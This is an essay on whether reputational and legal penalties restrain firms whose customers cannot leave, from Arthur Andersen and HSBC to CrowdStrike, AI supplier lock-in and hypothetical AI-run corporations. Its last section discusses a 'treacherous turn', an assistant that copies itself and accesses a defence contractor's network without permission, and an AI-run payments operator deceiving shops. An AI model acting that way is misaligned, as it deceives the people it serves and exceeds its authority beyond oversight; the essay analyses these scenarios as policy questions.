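A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002. The firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it. The fine was only $500,000, but about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, according to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then the firm had no business left.

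Many prosecutors concluded that charging a large company could put it out of business and punish thousands of innocent employees, and they came to prefer deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) for such firms.

But Andersen is a poor guide to firms with captive customers. Its clients could hire any of the other four big auditors, and hundreds had done so before the verdict. Clients paid Andersen largely because investors trusted its signature, and SEC rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies. The leaving share (φ) was therefore close to 1. A conviction is much less likely to put a firm out of business when its customers can't leave. PG&E, for example, still supplies northern California after two sets of felony convictions.

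Andersen's collapse made the remaining auditors harder to punish. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted to helping rich clients evade tax. Destroying KPMG would have left large companies with three big auditors to choose from. Some would have had fewer, because an auditor has to be independent of the companies it audits. KPMG paid $456 million and received a deferred prosecution agreement.

### HSBC and the banks that pleaded guilty

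In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. It had also handled payments for countries under US sanctions. HSBC paid $1.92 billion, about five weeks of its pre-tax profit for the year. It also accepted a monitor under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors charged none of its employees.

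A conviction for money laundering would have required regulators to consider revoking the subsidiary's licence. In 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution, but that their superiors had overruled them out of concern for the financial system.

Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because criminal charges might hurt the national or even the world economy. Two months later he insisted that no bank was too big to jail.

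Prosecutors did then convict some very large banks. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in July 2014 to criminal charges over payments for countries under sanctions, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. In a speech that year, Leslie Caldwell, who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said the bank's compliance staff had let illegal transactions continue because the "commercial stakes are significant". In 2015 four more large banks pleaded guilty to manipulating currency markets. The SEC waived restrictions that would otherwise have applied to them automatically, much as agencies do for defence contractors. So prosecutors can convict an indispensable bank, but usually only after other officials have made sure the conviction won't seriously damage it.

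### Are large companies treated more leniently?

Garrett (2023), a law professor who has tracked federal prosecutions of organizations since the early 2000s, told a Senate committee that billion-dollar penalties had become regular. But he described a persistent concern that the largest corporate offenders escape punishment that is routine in smaller cases.

The type of settlement seems to vary with firm size. Alexander and Arlen's *Does Conviction Matter?* describes deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) as federal prosecutors' preferred way of settling criminal cases against publicly held firms. Most convicted companies are not publicly held. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* counts 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Judging by Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, courts convicted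 more than 80 organizations in each of those years, so public companies made up at most about 6% of the total.

That doesn't prove that prosecutors go easy on large firms. Most American companies are small and private, so we would expect most convicted companies to be too. Large firms may also have better compliance programmes and more evidence to offer against individual employees.

The count of 51 companies comes from Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2012), which examined whether convictions kill companies. Of the 51, 36 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but Markoff found that their convictions were not the cause. He concluded that prosecutors should seek many more convictions and keep deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs)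 for cases where a conviction would threaten a company's core business, as it did at Andersen.

This is good evidence that most large companies could survive a conviction. It is weaker evidence about the companies prosecutors worried about most, because they were the most likely to get a DPA and so be missing from the sample. Even if prosecutors had picked the 51 companies at random, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure risk of nearly 6%. That risk might be acceptable for a bicycle maker, but not for a bank whose collapse could start a financial crisis.

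### Does a conviction carry more stigma?

If Markoff is right, prosecutors gave up a useful tool for no good reason. But Alexander and Arlen argue that prosecutors gave up very little, because a deferred prosecution agreement can damage a firm's reputation as much as a guilty plea does.

On this view, customers and lenders withdraw when they learn something that makes the firm look riskier to deal with. A settlement can include the same admissions, fines and compulsory reforms with or without a conviction, so they learn nothing new from the guilty plea itself. A conviction could still be informative if prosecutors reserved it for the firms most likely to offend again. Alexander and Arlen doubt that they do, since the choice often depends on other things, such as how much harm a conviction would cause. They also doubt that managers often have the firm plead guilty to protect themselves, because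 independent directors and senior prosecutors would have to agree.

A DPA does not necessarily protect a firm from a ban on government contracts either. An agency can ban a firm that has only signed a DPA, or exempt one that has been convicted. Prosecutors can also arrange for a subsidiary to plead guilty if a ban on that subsidiary would do no harm.

The argument is theoretical, and some customers may care about a conviction for moral reasons, regardless of what it tells them about risk. It also applies only to people who can act on what they learn. Alexander and Arlen say that customers will demand better terms if they have enough market power, which Equifax's consumers and PG&E's households lack. For such firms, a DPA and a conviction may well carry equal stigma, but only because neither drives away many customers.

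For such firms, it matters more whether the settlement changes how they operate. A monitor or a compulsory reform can reduce misconduct even if no customer reacts, and prosecutors can require either one with or without a conviction. The record is mixed. Boeing broke its agreement, and the judge in PG&E's case admitted failure when the company's probation ended.

### Managers can lose their jobs even when the firm is safe

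Suppose an executive would earn $2 million in bonuses by hiding a problem, and would lose $20 million in future pay, shares and fines if anyone found out. Hiding it is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. This calculation doesn't include φ, so the threat of personal penalties could restrain managers even at a firm whose customers can't leave.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 cases of false accounting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those had been explicitly fired. Many also lost money through fines, the falling value of their shares and restrictions on future employment. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, and prison sentences averaged 4.3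 years.

These penalties are heavy, but they fell on people the authorities had already caught and named. Some would have changed jobs anyway during cases that lasted for years. Estimates of how often chief executives leave after serious misreporting range from 29% to 88%. The penalties may also have become lighter. CPA Practice Advisor, describing research on 237 cases from 2003 to 2015, says a shift in enforcement priorities had eased the consequences of misreporting. In a 2013 survey, 60% of chief financial officers thought firms misreport because they expect not to be caught.

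Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the firm was better governed. If customers cannot leave and the fine is small, shareholders lose little, so the board has less reason to dismiss anyone. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Facebook, kept his job after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

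Boards sometimes act against executives even when customers stay. Wells Fargo's directors took back about $69 million from its chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. Tolstedt later pleaded guilty to obstructing bank examiners and received probation. Equifax and Boeing also replaced their chief executives. All three firms faced intense pressure from politicians and the press, so managers at firms whose misconduct attracts less attention may have less to fear.

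Prosecutors also find it harder to charge individuals in large firms, where responsibility is often spread among so many people that nobody can show who knew what. By Garrett's count, they charged employees in only about a third of the cases they settled between 2001 and 2014 with DPAs or non-prosecution agreements (NPAs), in which they don't file charges against the firm.

### Should fines rise with market power?

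If customers punish a dominant firm less, courts could make up the difference. Von Meyerinck and colleagues suggest that punitive damages may need to increase with a firm's market power to deter misconduct as well as they do at firms with less market power.

The honesty condition shows how much larger a fine would have to be. With a chance p of discovery, and a fine F on top of the lost business, honesty pays when

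F ≥ g/p − φδπ/(1−δ)

Suppose a firm could gain $100 million by cheating, with an even chance of being caught and future profit worth $900 million. If 20% of its customers would leave once it was caught, it would lose $180 million of that profit, and a $20 million fine would be enough to deter it. If only 2% would leave, the fine would have to be $182 million.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that the reputational loss from the accounting frauds it covered was about 7.5 times the formal penalties. A firm that lost no business would therefore need penalties about 8.5 times as large to suffer the same total loss.

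But market power is an imperfect guide to φ. Firms that harm people they don't do business with lose few customers even in competitive markets, and New York's garages gained customers by cheating on emissions tests. It would be better to base the fine on φ itself if anyone could measure it, but even with years of hindsight, plausible estimates for Equifax range from below 0.01 to about 0.09. Courts might do better to set the fine at g/p and reduce it only if the firm can show that customers have left.

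Captive customers might also end up paying the fine. In theory, a single fine for past misconduct shouldn't affect prices, because a firm that could earn more by charging more would already be doing so. The tobacco settlements did raise prices, because the payments depended on each year's sales. When a utility is fined, its regulator decides whether customers or shareholders pay.

The most serious problem is that the fine needed to deter misconduct may be more than the firm can afford. If only 3.5% of misconduct comes to light, deterring a $100 million fraud would take a fine of almost $2.9 billion. Officials afraid of bankrupting a firm might never impose it, and then the threat wouldn't deter anyone. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed making companies pay such fines in new shares, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake without taking cash the firm needs to operate.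 But compensation then depends on the share price, as PG&E's fire victims found.

Very large fines, like the threat of losing customers, give firms more reason to hide misconduct. Alexander and Arlen note that prosecutors can counteract this by reducing penalties for firms that report their own misconduct.

Federal sentencing guidelines already raise fines for organizations with more employees if senior staff took part in a crime or tolerated it. But the number of employees is a poor guide to whether customers can leave. A supermarket chain can have a huge workforce and many competitors, while a small firm may be the only maker of a part that every submarine needs.

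### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has been easing punishment for companies that cooperate. In March 2026 it adopted a policy for all its corporate criminal cases under which firms that report their own misconduct may pay much less or avoid charges. If they also cooperate fully, they won't have to accept a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Under an earlier amendment, described on the Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page, a firm can qualify for leniency even if a whistleblower has reported it first, provided it comes forward within 120 days of hearing the complaint.

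These terms may especially suit firms with captive customers. Other firms that confess still risk losing business, but a firm with a φ near zero can confess, avoid charges and keep its customers. That should bring more misconduct to light. It also means the firm risks little by committing the misconduct, unless prosecutors pursue the people responsible.

Federal prosecutions of companies had been falling before this policy. Courts convicted 80 organizations in the 2024 fiscal year, 29% fewer than the year before and the lowest number in three decades, as Public Citizen reports. For 2025, Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counts 21 guilty pleas, five NPAs, three DPAs and five decisions not to prosecute, and sees signs of a slowdown. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 such outcomes, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83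 in 2023. It argues that this is no dramatic change, since complicated cases always slow down when the administration changes. (Two law firms counting similar outcomes got totals of 34 and 74, so neither should be taken as exact.)

Other enforcement figures are also mixed. The Criminal Division's Fraud Section settled about as many corporate cases in 2025 as in 2024, according to *2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year in Review* (2026). But prosecutions for financial fraud fell to 51, the fewest in a decade, compared with a ten-year average of 73, according to Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime* (2026). The Justice Department also dropped 23,000 criminal investigations in the administration's first six months, according to *Trump's Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration* (Morales and Armstrong, 2026). These included white-collar cases, but many concerned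 drugs and other crimes.

By July 2026, 12 companies had pleaded guilty that year and at least six had signed deferred prosecution agreements, according to Common Dreams, citing the Wall Street Journal. Officials said they were concentrating on employees instead of companies. Yet in cases involving the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the medical company Abbott and the American bank EagleBank, they charged neither the company nor any individual, even though prosecutors thought executives or managers had been involved. EagleBank is a regional bank with many competitors, so leniency isn't confined to giants. The administration has cancelled enforcement actions it inherited against 205 corporations, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen cited in *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*.

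The department has also put more people on fraud cases. It created a National Fraud Enforcement Division in 2026 and planned to staff it with about 500 lawyers and other employees by late August. Corporate misconduct is one of the division's five priorities, according to King & Spalding's *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Is Open for Business*.

Senior officials may override prosecutors, however. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reported in November 2026 that Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, had a pattern of intervening in pending criminal cases involving corporations. If companies can get a case reconsidered by appealing to senior officials, the ones with the best lawyers and political connections are likely to benefit most, whether or not anyone depends on them.

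## How easily can customers leave a supplier of critical software or AI?

A business can usually replace its software more easily than a household can replace its power company. But switching may take months, and a mistake during the switch could stop the business from operating, so the business may stay with a supplier that has served it badly.

### CrowdStrike after the outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike's shares fell by more than a third in about two weeks, though they had recovered by November.

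CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers after the outage. CrowdStrike (2024) reported gross retention of over 97% for August to October, its first full quarter after the outage. Gross retention is the share of existing subscription revenue that customers don't cancel, excluding extra purchases. The rate had fallen by less than half a percentage point, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and revenue was 29% higher than a year earlier.

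New business suffered more. CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew by $153 million that quarter, down from about $223 million in the same quarter of 2023. Morningstar reports that sales to large companies took 15% longer to complete, probably because boards examined them more closely. But the slowdown didn't last. CrowdStrike (2025) reports growth of $265 million in the same quarter a year later, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) gives $419.2 million for the year after that.

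If CrowdStrike never made up the $70 million shortfall, and profit moves in line with recurring revenue, the leaving share (φ) was about 0.017. This estimate is probably too low, because the company gave customers discounts to keep them, and sales may have been weak in other quarters.

CrowdStrike's retention figures don't show whether customers stayed because they were locked in or because they forgave the company. Customers had installed its software on every machine, and removing it could have left them open to attack. But rivals were eager to take them, and some may still have thought CrowdStrike was the best choice. In Hörner's model, one bad result barely changes what people think of a firm with a long good record. A botched update is also weak evidence of how well the software stops hackers.

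### Microsoft and the US government

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). They stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, CIO Dive reports.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks for the US government, concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack was preventable. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes its finding that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", particularly because so many others depend on the company.

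The government kept using Microsoft, and its approval of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud for sensitive government work, helps explain why. According to a ProPublica investigation, FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, asked Microsoft for security information and received only part of it. Agencies could use GCC High during the review, which lasted almost five years. By late 2024 the Justice and Energy departments and much of the defence industry relied on it. FedRAMP's reviewers still had unanswered questions, but they approved the product, largely because it was already in use across Washington.

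Refusing approval at the start would have caused the government little trouble, but by the end it would have forced whole departments to move their email and files, so Microsoft had much less reason to fear a refusal.

ProPublica also points out that cloud companies pay the outside assessors who check their security for FedRAMP. That gives the assessors a motive to be lenient, as New York garages had when they tested their own customers' cars. Another ProPublica investigation found that Microsoft had for years used staff in China and other countries to maintain cloud systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

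The State Department detected the 2023 intrusion using activity logs that Microsoft included only in a more expensive subscription. Complaints did lead Microsoft to agree to give more customers those logs at no extra charge.

### What ties a business to one AI model

AI is also a concentrated market. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI. Even if the three had equal shares, the market's HHI would be at least 0.21, about the same as that of a market with four or five equal firms. Still, a customer unhappy with one of the three has at least two others to try.

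In a fast-growing market, an AI supplier can lose its lead even if few customers leave, because new spending goes elsewhere. Menlo Ventures, which invests in the AI developer Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. Yet only 11% of the businesses Menlo surveyed had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A scandal may therefore hurt a supplier more now than it will when growth slows.

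Changing AI models is costly for several reasons. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that an application built around one model's quirks may be hard to "transplant" to another. Prompts (written instructions) that work well with one model may work badly with another, so a business has to rewrite and retest them. Some businesses also fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. They can usually take the examples to a new supplier but not the fine-tuned model, so they have to pay for the training again.

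Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using other software, probably make it harder for a business to leave its supplier. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the business's accounts and limits on what it can spend, and the business has to check that a new model stays within those limits before letting it make payments. Marciniak (2026) adds in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer may have adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's cloud.

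Some features of the AI market make leaving easier. The leading models can do many of the same jobs, and some cloud services sell several of them through one account. A business can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't withdraw a copy the business already has, and the business keeps any version it has fine-tuned.

A business can also make leaving easier by keeping a backup. Suppose moving an insurer's claims system to another model would cost $2 million, and leaving after a scandal would be worth only $1 million to the insurer, so it stays. If it had spent $150,000 a year keeping the system ready to run on a second model, moving might cost only $300,000, and it would leave. But it has to pay for the backup every year, even if there is never a scandal. Any resulting improvement in the supplier's behaviour also benefits customers without a backup,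 so too few businesses are likely to keep one to discipline the supplier.

Customers who switch to a rival AI model may still depend on the same supplier. Marciniak points out that rival models may run on the same company's cloud or chips. And if many customers left one supplier at once and its rivals lacked the spare computing power to serve them, those customers would have to wait, as Boeing's would have had to wait for Airbus jets.

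People who use a chatbot at home have less tying them to its supplier. In early 2026, campaigners urged people to quit ChatGPT. After its maker, OpenAI, signed an agreement with the US military, American uninstalls of the app rose by an estimated 295% in one day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Like the surge in travellers filtering out the 737 MAX, this was a large percentage rise from a small base, and a one-day figure doesn't show how many people stayed away.

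### Why locked-in customers may stop checking

Lock-in can weaken legal penalties as well as reputational ones. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI supplier and a business that uses its system. Events happen in this order:

1. The supplier chooses how open to inspection its system will be and how much to do to prevent harm.
2. The business adopts the system if it is open enough to meet a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
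3. The system may or may not cause harm. The supplier expects a larger penalty when harm is more likely and when inspection and monitoring are more likely to produce evidence of it.

Evidence about a supplier is useful to a business customer only if the customer can act on it, for example by threatening to leave or demanding compensation. High switching costs make such threats less believable, so the customer monitors the supplier less. The regulator then gets less evidence, so the supplier expects smaller penalties and does less to prevent harm.

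The supplier still meets the minimum requirement for openness, because otherwise it would have no customers. It goes no further, because extra openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, in which the supplier's paperwork is in order but it prevents less harm than would be best for society.

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the supplier does nothing. It reduces this by an amount x, and the business monitors at a level m. The two choices depend on each other:

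m = (0.6 − x) × exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + s)

x = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + A

where

- s is the switching cost;
- A is the extra threat of penalties created by independent audits;
- 0.2 is the required minimum of openness;
- exp is the exponential function, and x can't go above 0.6.

In the first equation, the business monitors more when there is more harm left to find and less when switching is expensive. In the second, the supplier prevents more harm when it expects closer monitoring or tougher audits.

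| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Audits (A) | Monitoring (m) | Harm prevented (x) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability, which here means that customers can cheaply move their work to another supplier, reduces expected harm by about a quarter. Adding audits eliminates the harm, and the business stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find.

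The last row makes portability look more important than it is. In this example, any A above about 0.42 eliminates the harm, whatever the switching cost. Without audits, the same equations give expected harm of 0.21 if switching is free and 0.42 if it is impossible. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to match a real market, so they don't show how much either reform would help.

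The model has only one supplier and leaves out reputation, so the supplier loses no business when harm is discovered. The effect it describes therefore adds to that of the fall in φ. In the earlier example of fines, it took a $182 million fine to deter a firm that had a 50% chance of being caught and would lose only 2% of its customers. If lock-in also made customers less watchful and cut the chance of being caught to 40%, the fine would have to be $232 million.

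One weakness of the model is that monitoring only helps a business recover its losses, when in practice it can also prevent them. A hospital that can't change its AI supplier has good reason to check the system's advice carefully, because catching an error protects its patients. Lock-in could therefore make some customers more watchful.

Customers may still find it hard to see what has gone wrong. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lender whose model scores loan applications less and less accurately as the lender moves into a new group of borrowers. The model answers every request on time, so tests for outages don't detect the problem.

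Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that an audit adds little if the auditor isn't really independent, and FedRAMP's assessors show how that can happen.

### Would governments rescue an AI company?

Lenders may keep funding an AI company after a scandal because they expect the government to rescue it, as some do with large banks. Users may keep paying it because they can't operate without its service. People call a company too big to fail for either reason, but sometimes only one applies. For example, a firm that builds data centres might be easy to replace but owe so much to banks and pension funds that officials would fear letting it collapse. A model supplier might have few debts but run software that thousands of hospitals need.

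A company's service can also continue when its investors take heavy losses. PG&E kept supplying power throughout its bankruptcy, while its shareholders lost most of their money. An AI company's service could likewise continue under court supervision or a new owner, if enough engineers stayed and someone paid for the computing.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips, but later said OpenAI wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal rescue. He argued that the United States had at least five major AI developers, and that if one failed, the others would take its place.

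Sacks' argument works best if one company fails by itself. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, is more worried that the whole industry could fail together. He writes that nearly $1 trillion will go into expanding AI in 2026, much of it through opaque debts, and that investors may be assuming a rescue like the one in 2008. He wants Congress to make clear that there won't be one. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer also urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout.

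Investors may not believe promises to refuse bailouts. Schiff recalls that the officials who had called the mortgage crisis contained were asking Congress for a bailout in 2008. A promise to refuse would be more credible if the industry owed less when a crisis began, and Schiff also wants regulators to take precautions beforehand. The promise would be even more credible if users could manage without the failed company.

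Share prices don't show whether lenders expect a rescue, because a rescue mainly protects creditors, not shareholders. Schiff reports that the sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days of a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and its former chief executive. Shareholders clearly expected to lose money, but lenders may still have expected a rescue. A better test would be whether AI companies' borrowing costs rise as much after bad news as those of similar firms that nobody would rescue.

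Trout and colleagues suggest that governments might help cover AI catastrophes too large for private insurers, alongside a fund that the leading developers would own jointly. They warn that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. Such a scheme would pay for damage instead of saving a particular company. Like California's wildfire fund, though, it could leave suppliers with less reason to prevent the damage. For ordinary insurance, they propose testing AI systems and charging more for risky ones, and a public scheme could do the same.

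### Britain's rules for critical suppliers

British regulators are preparing for the possibility that users can't do without a supplier. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. Around three-quarters of the country's financial firms were already using AI by then, as Shelby notes, and commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated.

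Financial firms must also work out what each important service depends on, decide how much disruption they could tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. Shelby proposes ranking each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it, and planning how to cope if it stops working.

These rules are meant to keep services running, not to punish misconduct. But a bank that has practised moving its fraud checks to another model could also leave its supplier over a scandal, so the rules might raise φ as a side effect. Whether they do depends on the bank's fallback plan. If the plan is to have staff check payments by hand, the bank might get through a week's outage but couldn't afford to work that way permanently, and its supplier would know this.

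The 2023 law also lets regulators bar a designated company from supplying financial firms. Regulators would face the same difficulty as the Pentagon does with Raytheon, because the Treasury designates only companies that financial firms would struggle to replace.

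## Would reputation restrain an AI-run organization that nobody can do without?

People still run the companies that sell AI. In an AI-run organization, AI systems would make most of the operating and strategic decisions. Some economists and lawyers expect such organizations to behave tolerably well, for much the same reasons that ordinary firms do. Their case is reasonable if the organization has competitors, but much weaker if the economy can't do without it.

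### The optimists' case

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson expects many organizations to supply AIs, and expects "law and competition" to push them towards AIs that behave lawfully and give customers what they want. He says these organizations test their AIs closely because they are liable for the "damages and embarrassments" that the AIs cause. Unlike damages awarded by a court, embarrassment hurts a firm only if someone then stops dealing with it.

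Hanson accepts that firms sometimes pollute, or cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but thinks such cases are rare. If an AI's failure might hurt outsiders more than the organization behind it, Hanson would extend legal liability and perhaps require insurance. None of this requires AIs to care about people. Hanson writes that economists think people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and sees no reason the same threats shouldn't work on AIs.

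In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. If the A-corp harmed someone, a court could take away some of these resources, so the AIs running it would have a reason to prevent harm even if they didn't care about the law.

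This argument depends mostly on law, though Arbel and colleagues expect long-lived A-corps to "cultivate reputations" and cautious customers to avoid any that couldn't pay for the damage they might do. They point out that market pressure works only when people can choose whom they deal with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose its operator. Arbel and colleagues therefore want governments to eventually require AIs that act in public to do so through registered A-corps.

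For reputation to keep an AI-run organization honest, four things would have to be true:

1. The organization values its future dealings.
2. People discover its misconduct and attribute it to the right organization.
3. Those people can withdraw something it needs.
4. It would lose more than it gained.

Human-run firms have to meet the same conditions, and indispensable ones often fail the third.

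### How much do AIs run in 2026?

A-corps don't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues note that nobody has built the public registry A-corps would need, and that Delaware corporate law requires directors to be human. The nearest precedents are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognize organizations whose members govern them through software.

So far, AIs have run much smaller operations. They have planned and hosted a live event, and the AI company Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could run a small shop. But they are quickly becoming able to work longer by themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. They also cite METR, which evaluates AI models. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months, and newer data suggest every four.

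That is still far from running a payments network for years. But an organization could become AI-run without any change in the law if its human directors got used to approving whatever the software recommended.

### Would it value future business?

An A-corp that ran out of money could no longer buy computing power, so its AIs would stop running. Arbel and colleagues argue that this gives the AIs a reason to protect the A-corp's assets, and that A-corps that waste their assets will die out. They use "goal" to mean only that an AI tends to act in ways that bring about some result, and they don't claim that AIs want or fear anything.

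An AI manager might be more patient than a human one because it has no retirement ahead and no annual bonus to collect. That would raise the discount factor, δ, in the honesty condition. But an AI told by its owners to maximize this quarter's profit could be very impatient. Owners can influence an AI's goals without fully controlling them, so δ is hard to predict.

The idea that careless A-corps die out also applies poorly to indispensable ones. If a country's payments would stop when their operator ran out of money, the government would presumably lend it some, so even a careless operator would survive.

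A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only while it depends on others. Safety researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would give AIs a lawful way to build up assets, which makes going rogue less attractive, and that courts could see and confiscate those assets. They also expect other A-corps that profit from trade to help stop one that turned on the rest. These are fair points about a world of many similar A-corps. But if the rogue A-corp handled everyone's payments, the others would have to rely on it to fund their efforts to stop it.

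### Would people know what it had done?

Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home connection has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility. Nobody can be punished through a bad reputation here, because nobody knows who was responsible.

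It also matters whether the AI that suffers the consequences is the one that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If people always blame Anna, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame, and people would have to punish both. Copies of an AI could be like either pair, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

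An A-corp would sign each of its actions with a digital certificate that anyone could check against the registry. The law would treat every signed action as the A-corp's own, so it couldn't excuse itself by claiming that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority. The signatures would also show which AI had authorized each action, and investigators of human firms rarely have such a complete record.

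People could easily identify an organization that handled most of an economy's payments, but they would have trouble finding out what it had done. A signature shows who made a calculation but doesn't show whether they did it honestly. Hanson recommends testing AIs in unusual situations, especially for deception, but concedes that an AI may become freer to serve its own ends when its owners can't follow its work, which Hanson compares to managers taking advantage of distant shareholders.

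### A payments operator that most of an economy uses

Hanson's argument assumes that the best AIs have "many similarly able competitors". A commenter on the blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* made a similar claim, that a firm would soon notice a problem and look into it if unhappy customers were "rapidly switching". Another replied that switching software is often expensive, that there are rarely more than a few comparable suppliers, and that firms struggle to tell which fault lost them which sale. A firm whose customers can't switch wouldn't see its revenue fall.

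Suppose an AI-run operator handles $10 trillion of payments a year, which is most of an economy's spending, and earns $10 billion in annual profit. With δ at 0.9, its future profit is worth $90 billion. It then starts telling shops that payments take two days to clear, when they take one. This lets it hold an extra day's payments, about $27 billion, at all times. At 4% interest, it earns an extra $1.1 billion a year, or $3.3 billion over three years.

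If the operator has a 50% chance of being caught, honesty pays only if being caught would cost it at least $6.6 billion. A court could make it repay the $3.3 billion, but the other $3.3 billion would have to come from further penalties or lost business. If it all came from lost business, the leaving share, φ, would have to be at least 3.7%.

Whether that many customers would leave depends on the cost of switching. A shop that takes $1 million a year loses about $110 a year in interest because of the delay, which is worth roughly $1,000 today if it continues forever. If connecting the shop's tills and accounts to another operator costs $3,000 in programmer's time, the shop will stay. If an AI can do the same work for $300, switching is worthwhile. The best reply to the worry about lock-in is that AI could remove a good part of the cost of changing suppliers, including AI-run ones.

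But dropping the operator could also lose the shop some customers. Suppose 80% of them have only the operator's app, and one in ten of those would go to another shop rather than pay some other way. The shop would then lose 8% of its sales. If it makes 20 cents on each dollar of those sales, it would give up $16,000 a year to save $110. It could accept a rival's payments as well, but the operator would still handle every payment from people who had only its app.

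Cheaper software doesn't reduce this network effect, but a government could remove much of it by making the operator send payments to rivals' accounts and accept payments from them, as telephone companies connect each other's calls. The shop could then leave without losing any customers. Building this in at the start would be easier than adding it later, when the operator would have a strong incentive to make the connection slow or awkward.

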